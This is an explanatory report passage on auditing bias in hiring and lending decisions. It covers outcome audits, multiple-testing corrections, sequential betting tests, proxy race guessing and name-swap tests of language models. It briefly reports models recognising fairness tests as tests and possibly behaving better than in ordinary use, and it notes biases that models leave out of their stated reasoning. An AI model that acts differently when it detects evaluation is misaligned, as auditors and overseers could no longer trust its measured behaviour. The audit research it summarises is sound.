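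The recruiters had some typical human faults. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. They also scored people differently at different times of day. Yet when all four recruiters rated the same 100 interviews, their scores had a correlation of 0.66, so their judgments were far from independent.

Recruiters in a Danish study contacted women and men at more equal rates than an AI system would have. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for candidates to contact. An AI system suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter may use or ignore the list. When recruiters ignored it, women's impact ratio was 0.81. The ratio would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had contacted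 the AI's top suggestions.

These ratios compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so part of the gap could reflect which jobs were vacant. But Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system also learned an old bias. Recruiters' past choices shaped its training data, and until September 2021 recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. Jobindex then hid both but never retrained the system during the 27 months of the study.

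The two studies may disagree partly because their recruiters had different information about the applicants. A bureaucratic rule of the kind Barocas and colleagues describe kept the Danish recruiters from seeing names and faces. In the American study, the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants, while the AI read only transcripts.

People and AI together may do better than either alone. When Jobindex's recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves, women's ratio rose to 0.85. In an earlier experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that showing evaluators an AI's scores closed a gender gap that otherwise disadvantaged women. The Jobindex figure is less certain because recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so those vacancies might have had a higher ratio anyway.

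## How can bias be found in the record of a system's decisions?

The impact ratios for Jobindex came from an outcome audit, which needs only a list of past decisions and each person's group, not access to the model. The calculation is simple, but it can miss a bias or suggest one that isn't there, depending on which decisions the auditor combines.

### Testing a gap

The auditor starts with a table that has one row per application, showing the job, the date, the applicant's group and the decision, and calculates the selection rates and impact ratios from it. The significance test from the earlier examples, the two-sample z-test, has this general formula:

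z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If both groups had the same underlying rate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer uses one model for two jobs, with these results:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio | Size of z |
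|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs finds no overall gap, because the gaps in the individual jobs cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators and auditors to measure adverse impact separately for each position, as they did for pymetrics.

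Pooling decisions across jobs can also create a gap between groups that a model treats alike in each job. Suppose the model selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of 100 people in group X apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and the numbers are reversed for group Y, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54.

Testing each job separately makes a gap harder to detect, because each test uses fewer people. If job 1 had only 10 applicants per group and the model selected 8 and 4 of them, the ratio would still be 0.5, but z would fall to about 1.8 and the test would not detect the gap. Fisher's exact test is better for small samples, and it gives a 17% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. But if 20 such jobs all favoured group X, pooling them would give a z of about 8. An auditor therefore has to test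 the jobs both separately and together.

The four-fifths threshold comes from 1978 US guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidance on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Without the guidance, auditors can still calculate the ratio, but employers may have less reason to ask for it.

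### An audit in Barcelona

Barcelona's city employment agency, Barcelona Activa, finds candidates for local employers. Its staff search a database run by the vendor TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

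The shortlists were less equal, though women and men had almost the same chance of a place for jobs paying under €15,000. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones. Among people aged 46 to 55, it was 0.77.

These gaps are in shortlisting, but the equal totals that Galdón-Clavell presents as hiding them are for hiring, a later stage. Women had the lower shortlisting rate in every age band, so comparing the overall shortlisting rates of men and women would probably also have shown a gap. The audit is better evidence for checking every stage of a process than for splitting the data into smaller groups.

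The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit of selection rates cannot detect this, because people missing from the records have no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. The cause may simply be a rule for cleaning the data.

Checking one trait at a time can hide a gap, just as pooling jobs can. Suppose a model selects 60% of Black men and White women but 40% of White men and Black women, with equal numbers in all four groups. The selection rate is then 50% for Black applicants, White applicants, men, and women. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, therefore recommends that audits also report results for combinations of traits.

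### When an auditor runs many tests

Each additional job or subgroup tested is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 1,000 jobs that are all fair, about 50 will show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, mainly for jobs with many applicants, where luck rarely produces a ratio that low.

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 jobs are biased, and the tests catch 80 of them. About 45 of the 900 fair jobs will also fail, so 36% of the 125 flagged jobs will be false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used, keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to a chosen level, such as 5%. It uses each test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same underlying rate. The auditor takes three steps:

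1. Rank the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give the job in place k a limit of 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of jobs.
3. Find the last job in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flag that job and all those above it.

Suppose ten jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030, 0.045 and four values above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would flag six jobs. With the correction, the limits for those six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so the third job is the last to meet its limit and the auditor flags three. The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply a limit of 0.005 to every job and flag only two.

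The correction reduced the number of pymetrics positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. It does not show that the other 54 are free of adverse impact, because whether a position stays on the list depends partly on which others the auditor tested with it. An employer investigated alone would face the uncorrected test. Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the commission can choose to investigate only employers whose positions show adverse impact.

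### Watching a system continuously

A single audit may soon be out of date. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded change to the software. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because the overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. But if men and women were about equally numerous and women had the lower rate in both years, women's impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87.

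Frequent checks again raise the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests a fair system on each month's new decisions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, in the first year and 95% within five years. The auditor can keep the total chance below 5% by testing at the 2.5% level in the first month and halving the level each month. But by the twelfth month, the p-value would have to be below about 0.00001, and the audit would miss most real gaps.

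Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that an auditor can check after every decision. They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. In each round, the auditor takes one decision from group X and one from group Y, counting a selection as 1 and a rejection as 0, and multiplies the sceptic's money by

1 + λ(decision for X − decision for Y)

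where λ is the share of the money staked on X doing better. With λ at 0.2, the sceptic gains 20% when the system selects only the person from X and loses 20% when it selects only the person from Y. Otherwise the money stays the same.

If the system selects both groups at the same rate, the sceptic gains nothing on average, however they bet. The chance that their money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check.

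Suppose instead the system selects 60% of group X and 40% of group Y. The sceptic wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the rounds and loses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The money grows at an average rate of

0.36 × ln 1.2 + 0.16 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.03

per round, and reaches $20 after about ln 20 / 0.03 = 100 rounds. In practice the auditor doesn't know in advance which group does worse, so the method adjusts λ after each round based on the results so far. A gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

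Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated standard tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated tests raised far too many false alarms, and with a correction they were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also detected the change when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. It might miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

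A regulator may tolerate a small gap, and the sceptic can then bet that the real gap exceeds the limit. The closer the real gap is to the limit, the longer the test takes. If the limit is 3 points, a 5-point gap takes about as long to detect as a 2-point gap would with no tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, had the same difficulty with a different running test, which often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries when a model's gap was near the limit.

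Another extension handles several groups or regions at once. With ten regions, the usual correction raises the amount that one region's sceptic must reach from $20 to $200. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studied two other ways to combine the evidence, multiplying the sceptics' amounts and averaging them, which both keep the threshold at $20. If all ten regions have a slight gap and each sceptic has $2, no sceptic is near $200, but the product is $1,024. If one sceptic has $200 and the other nine have 50 cents each, the product is under 40 cents, but the average is $20.45. The paper's test uses both rules and works quickly in either situation. An alarm means that at least one region has a gap, but the auditor still has to find out which.

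Lenders could use related methods to check their models' accuracy. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monthly monitor for credit-risk models that takes the number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still identifies which loans will default. A recession that raises defaults everywhere should therefore not trigger the monitor.

### What a gap does not prove

Even when a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the groups may differ in ways that matter for the decision. Barcelona Activa's staff shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates but 5.8% of candidates from other EU countries. Some of the foreign candidates may have lacked the language skills the jobs required, but the records contain nothing about language, qualifications or experience.

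Where such details exist, an auditor can compare people who are alike in relevant respects, such as loan applicants with the same income, savings and credit score. A gap that remains is stronger evidence of bias, but it may still come from something the auditor left out. Adjusting for the wrong thing can also hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans in certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. The 2018 paper notes that an audit comparing only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination. Similarly, comparing only applicants with the same pymetrics score would show equal treatment by definition, whatever was wrong with the score.

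The model's target may also be biased. The health-risk score, for example, predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. If a pymetrics client had hired unfairly in the past, a model that scored applicants by their similarity to the client's current employees could match that target perfectly and repeat the unfairness.

Equal selection rates don't prove that a system is fair, either. If women who apply for a job are better qualified on average than the men, a model that selects both at the same rate may be biased against women.

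### Missing and guessed group membership

An outcome audit usually leaves out people whose group is unknown. In Barcelona, 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 380 of each state their sex. If a model selects half of the men and half of the women who stated it, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.0 in the audit. If the model also selected 60% of the other men and 30% of the other women, the true ratio would be 0.86, but the auditor could not tell this from the records.

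Auditors also leave out small groups. New York law allows them to exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they do so because they consider such groups too small to analyse, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). This reason is weak for large systems, since the reliability of a test depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the data. In a set of 100,000 applications, auditors could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a z-test to detect a gap of 5 percentage points.

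Some auditors guess the missing information. New York's audit rule forbids this, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, but US lending regulators have long relied on it because lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address:

chance of a group = (its share among people with that surname) × (share of the group living in that area) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

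Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. A resident with that surname has a (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is untrue when relatives live near one another.

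Wrong guesses about race mix the groups and so tend to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose a model selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 30% of the people labelled Black are really White, and 5% of those labelled White are really Black, the measured rates are about 59% and 50%. The labelling errors raise the ratio to 0.84, which is enough for the model to pass the four-fifths rule.

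The errors can also make a gap look larger. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared guessed race with the race that North Carolina voters reported, using average car-insurance premiums for each postal area. The wrong guesses varied with the area's racial make-up and prosperity. A White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be mislabelled Black, and if premiums there are high for everybody, this error can widen the apparent racial gap. The guesses made the measured gaps too small in some analyses and too large in others. An auditor who has only guesses therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as big as the measured one.

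Results based on guessed race are sometimes close to those based on recorded race. In one test on US census data, *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) estimated an income gap of 0.034 from guessed race, compared with 0.028 from recorded race. But this was the comparison the method could measure best, and the margin of error was larger than the difference. The paper presents the result as a caution.

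Official data on race and sex may soon be scarcer in the United States. The Trump administration wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the make-up of their workforce every year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). An outcome audit doesn't depend on these reports, because they count employees, not applicants. But without them, employers would have one less reason to keep records of race and sex.

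### Checking decisions against later outcomes

If auditors know the actual outcomes, they can test whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in group X and 200 of 1,000 in group Y could do a job well, and a model selects 80% of the good applicants in each group and nobody else. The selection rates are 24% and 16%, a ratio of 0.67, and the gap is statistically significant. But the model selects good applicants at the same rate in both groups, so it meets the standard that computer scientists call equal opportunity.

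This test can use only the 500 good applicants, not all 2,000, so it needs more data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of equal opportunity needed considerably more cases than audits of selection rates. A bigger obstacle is that employers rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have done well.

Trying to equalise error rates can make a model worse for everybody. Tomar tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group, using predictions of income, employment and similar outcomes from US census surveys. The method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-served group. Most of the adjusted models were so inaccurate that an auditor following Tomar's rules would have rejected them. An audit that reported only the smaller gap between groups would have made them look like improvements.

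When outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, an auditor can compare how well accepted people from different groups did. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed this outcome test, and researchers have applied it to lending, hiring and police searches.

The test can go wrong even when a bank treats everyone alike. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In group X, half the borrowers have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance, so 75% repay. In group Y, a quarter have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance, so 67.5% repay. Group X repays more often because it has more very safe borrowers, but the test would wrongly suggest that it had to meet a higher standard. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality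 in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that it probably distorted the outcome test's results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, avoid many such mistakes by also comparing approval rates. They infer discrimination only if a group is approved less often and its borrowers repay more often. Under a common cut-off, a group with weaker applicants would be approved less often but would also repay less often, while a group with stronger applicants would be approved more often. A lower approval rate combined with a higher repayment rate therefore suggests that the group faced a stricter cut-off. In the example above, the test would not find discrimination against group X if the group was also approved more often.

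The proof assumes that one group's share of the applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment rises. This can fail when a bank is much better at predicting who will repay in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel show a case in which a bank lends to 38% of one group and 50% of another, and 67% of the first group's borrowers and 62% of the second's repay. The combined test would indicate discrimination, although the bank used the same cut-off for both groups. In data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and policing, the assumption held approximately. When the researchers applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

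Police searches suit this test because the officer learns at once whether the person was carrying anything illegal. An employer may wait a year to find out how good a new employee is, and then relies on a supervisor's rating, which may be biased too. Many organisations don't collect such results. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically record what happens to candidates after it sends a shortlist. It also keeps no record of the search terms its staff enter, and TalentClue doesn't disclose how it ranks profiles. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gaps but couldn't tell whether they came from the candidates, the software or the staff.

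## How can bias be found by changing one detail of a case?

The Barcelona audit could not show whether the men on the shortlists were better qualified than the women. A paired test avoids this problem by submitting the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name. Both versions list the same qualifications, so a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the changed detail.

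### From newspaper advertisements to language models

Social scientists developed the method to test people. In the best-known experiment, described in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring* reports that they answered 1,300 advertisements with about 5,000 résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, and a stronger résumé helped applicants with those names more than it helped applicants with African-American-sounding names.

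Bertrand and Mullainathan, like Kline and colleagues after them, had to put the names on different résumés and compare averages. With a language model, a tester can send exactly the same application under both names, in separate requests. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running their set of tests at under ten dollars per model.

### Counting the decisions that change

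Suppose a tester runs 1,000 applications through a screening model under two names, with these results:

| | Passes with second name | Fails with second name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with first name | 440 | 60 |
| Fails with first name | 30 | 470 |

The model passes 500 applications with the first name and 470 with the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 910 applications that got the same decision twice are no help in deciding whether the gap is due to chance. Only the other 90, called discordant pairs, matter. If the model had no preference between the names, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

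(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The z-test used in outcome audits gives a z of only 1.3 and would have missed the gap, because it treats the 2,000 decisions as if they were about 2,000 unrelated people.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases a tester needs. An outcome audit needs about 9,800 people per group to detect a 2-point gap reliably. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 pairs of profiles with Black and White names, its decisions differed in 5.8% of the pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect the same gap.

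The gap in pass rates can understate how often a name changes the decision. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 passed 953 profiles only under the White name and 443 only under the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. If the 120 applications in the worked example whose outcome depended on the name had split 60 to 60, the gap and McNemar's statistic would both have been zero.

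Bias can also appear when a model only describes applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the words of praise or criticism did, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions, with no consistent gap. An audit that compares only averages might not detect this instability.

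A model may decide differently when given the same application twice, so a different decision is not always due to the changed name. Testers can measure this random variation by repeating each case unchanged, but the comparison has to be fair. Morla and colleagues originally compared the spread between six groups of names with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was chance. After correcting the comparison, they found only small effects in hiring, and the names of White men got the lowest scores.

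### Tests of single models

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early large study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or a loan. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes", rather than just its answer, so they could detect shifts too small to change a decision. They then converted p to ln[p/(1 − p)], a scale on which a rise of 1 takes a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

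Claude 2.0 was more favourable to women, non-binary people and people who were not White than to White men. It was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Adding a statement that the law forbids considering such traits reduced the average effect to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. The answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. Morla and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks found such instructions stopped working in hiring once the prompts included realistic detail, so they may not work in practice.

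Tamkin and colleagues used invented people, each described in a paragraph. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, and rated women moderately higher than men. With one model, GPT-3.5, the researchers also tried rewording the instructions, leaving out the interviews, and replacing the racially diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the pattern stayed much the same.

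In January 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a US policy institute, published a broader test in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026). Rozado asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was good, such as a promotion, and 12 where it was bad, such as a layoff. Each person was paired with a document, and each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when being chosen was good and 48.7% of the time when it was bad. Ethnicity made very little difference.

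Rozado calls the preference for women small. But if an employer filled every vacancy by choosing this way between one man and one woman, men's impact ratio would be 43.6 / 56.4 = 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold.

Tests of the newest models have found less bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated profiles with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names on the five-point hiring scale, and the difference in yes-or-no hiring decisions was about 0.2 percentage points, which could be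 chance.

These results do not prove that the models are fair. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. It clearly detected a disparity of 0.25 places, but not one of 0.10. They also used only 12 profiles per field, so they may have missed biases that affect less typical applicants.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

Studies of language models differ on which group has the advantage. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites one study in which models favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, and another in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Some of the difference comes from testing different models, since Gao and colleagues found that a bias can reverse between versions.

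The result of such a test can depend as much on the question as on the model. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve a 4 out of 5. A model that scores them separately may give both a 4, leaving no gap to measure. If it has to choose between them, even a slight preference for women could determine its choice. Rozado cites an earlier study that fits this explanation. In that study, models chose female candidates more often in direct comparisons but scored men and women about equally when given one résumé at a time.

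Forced choice does not always favour the same group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested résumés that had no names but contained subtle cultural markers. When models scored the résumés and drew up a shortlist, those with male markers ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, men still ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Indian and Malay ones.

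In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. However, they allowed ties, and they acknowledge that part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to rank applicants without ties.

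Tests of different outputs can also find opposite biases. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when deciding whom to call for an interview. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. These results are compatible, since a model could select women for interviews more often and still estimate lower salaries for them.

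### The advantage of being listed first

In Rozado's test, the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their sex. When being chosen was a good outcome, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. Because the woman was listed first in half of the trials, these figures imply that the models chose her about 64% of the time when she came first and 49% when she came second. A tester who always listed the man first would have found almost no gap, and one who always listed the woman first would have found a gap about twice as large as the real one. This is why Bone and colleagues ran every comparison equally often in both orders.

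Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first of four gained 0.11 places in the ranking. This effect was larger than any demographic effect they measured in rankings, although the difference in size could be due to chance.

Long lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' preference for early options grew as the list got longer, in tests with up to 160 options. Reversing the numbers attached to the options did not remove the preference, so it came from the order itself. The tests did not involve hiring, but an employer who puts a hundred CVs into one prompt may be favouring those at the top. The effect is noise if the order is random, but an alphabetical order turns it into a bias against people whose surnames come late in the alphabet, which would recur at every employer that sorts applications the same way. Rozado recommends judging the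 candidates several times in random orders and averaging the results.

### What a changed name leaves out

A name can suggest class, religion or whether someone's family immigrated recently, as well as race or sex, so a tester may mistake a reaction to class for a reaction to race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely suggests only one attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names in their experiment. But when Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their test suggested, the models' impressions of social status tracked race. Whether the cause is class or race may not matter to an applicant who loses a job because of a name, but it affects what a developer should try to fix.

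Testers who add stronger signals risk changing the qualifications too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. A recruiter might reasonably expect those two people to earn different salaries, so the researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior HR expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the original gap.

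Models may also fail to recognise a signal. When four models had to identify the ethnic group in each full profile, they were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White ones. Otherwise, they usually answered that they could not tell. Even signals that models recognise are not interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals for the same group led to different average results.

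Removing names is a common remedy for bias, and a model that never receives a name will always pass a test that changes only names. Gaebler and colleagues warn that this gives limited assurance. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text. Previous jobs and ways of speaking can reveal both. A test of names would miss a bias that works through such clues, though an outcome audit might catch it.

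Models can also identify artificial tests as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them equal every time. When the researchers asked the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. A model that identifies a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. But the models also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so they may have done so simply because the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, such a test gives little idea of how the models treat real applicants, who are never identical.

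The researchers avoided this by rotating the names across applications of different quality, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level. The models' responses then identified the request as a fairness test, without being asked, only 2% of the time. The rotation has to be complete. In a side test of different wordings, Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally gave Black names to weaker applications, which created an apparent penalty of 0.32 points that disappeared when they compared the same applications.

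### Searching for biases nobody suspected

A paired test finds only the biases the tester thinks to look for. A model that marks down three-page CVs would pass any test that changes only names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the search for details that bias decisions. The program sorts a set of applications into ten groups of similar cases and shows a language model three from each. That model suggests details that might influence a decision, and writes versions of the applications with each detail added or removed. Another model discards a suggestion if its two versions also differ in other ways. It discarded 42% of the suggestions.

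The program then gives both versions to the model under test and applies McNemar's test to the results. It starts with a small sample and doubles it at each stage, dropping details unlikely to prove significant. If it tried 50 details, the Bonferroni correction would set the limit for p at 0.001, and the 60–30 split in the worked example would no longer be significant.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models that made decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. Like earlier researchers, they found preferences for women and for applicants with Black-sounding names, but they also found some less expected ones. QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to interview software engineers who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Two versions of Google's Gemma approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage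 points more often. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured people with better English.

Someone still has to decide which of these preferences are unfair. Good English might matter for some jobs, but it is harder to see why a formal tone should affect a loan. The program is also designed to report only influences that the model mostly leaves out of its written reasoning, so it omits biases that the model states openly.

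To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain traits, and the search found 85% of these planted biases. A single search can still miss a bias. In five runs on the same model and task, the search found a gender bias every time but the preference for better English only four times. The search also can't test a trait that the suggesting model never proposes. If the suggesting model and the tested model learned from similar text, the first may fail to propose a trait for the same reason that the second misjudges it. People who know the job can suggest more traits, and rejected applicants' complaints would be a good source of ideas.

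### One test for many employers

If 200 employers use the same model with the same instructions, a single test of 1,100 pairs of applications, or 2,200 requests, can cover all of them. The pairs can also include rare cases, such as applicants returning from a long illness, that no single employer sees often enough to check.

Employers write their own instructions and job advertisements, and these can change the result, so two employers could get opposite racial biases from the same model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that stereotypically masculine or feminine wording in an advertisement affected the models' gender bias. Some models favoured applicants who were not White when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some disadvantaged them when it stressed cultural fit.

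Technical settings can also affect the measured bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before rating applicants, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. A vendor's test with reasoning switched off may therefore poorly predict the bias a client will see with reasoning switched on.

The vendor can still reuse the applications and repeat the test with each client's instructions, advertisements and settings. This would take 440,000 requests for 200 employers, fewer than Gao and colleagues made in their race test. Knowing when to repeat the test is harder, because a customer may not know whether the model has changed.

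Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Every model gave more to founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford than to those from universities such as Utah and Sussex. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, but uses it to study how long a test result lasts. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. Its preference for elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, even though the dated version name and the prompts were the same. The cause is unknown, and the records from the first round did not include the name of the model that actually answered. The replacements for the other models also preferred elite universities, but to different degrees. Providers promised between zero and six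 months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised.

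## What can be learned from a model's explanations and internal workings?

A paired test can show that a name changes a model's decision, but not how. To find out how, an inspector could read the model's stated reasons or examine its internal calculations. The reasons are easier to get because most language models will write out reasoning (often called a chain of thought) before they answer. An employer might hope to catch bias by reading it.

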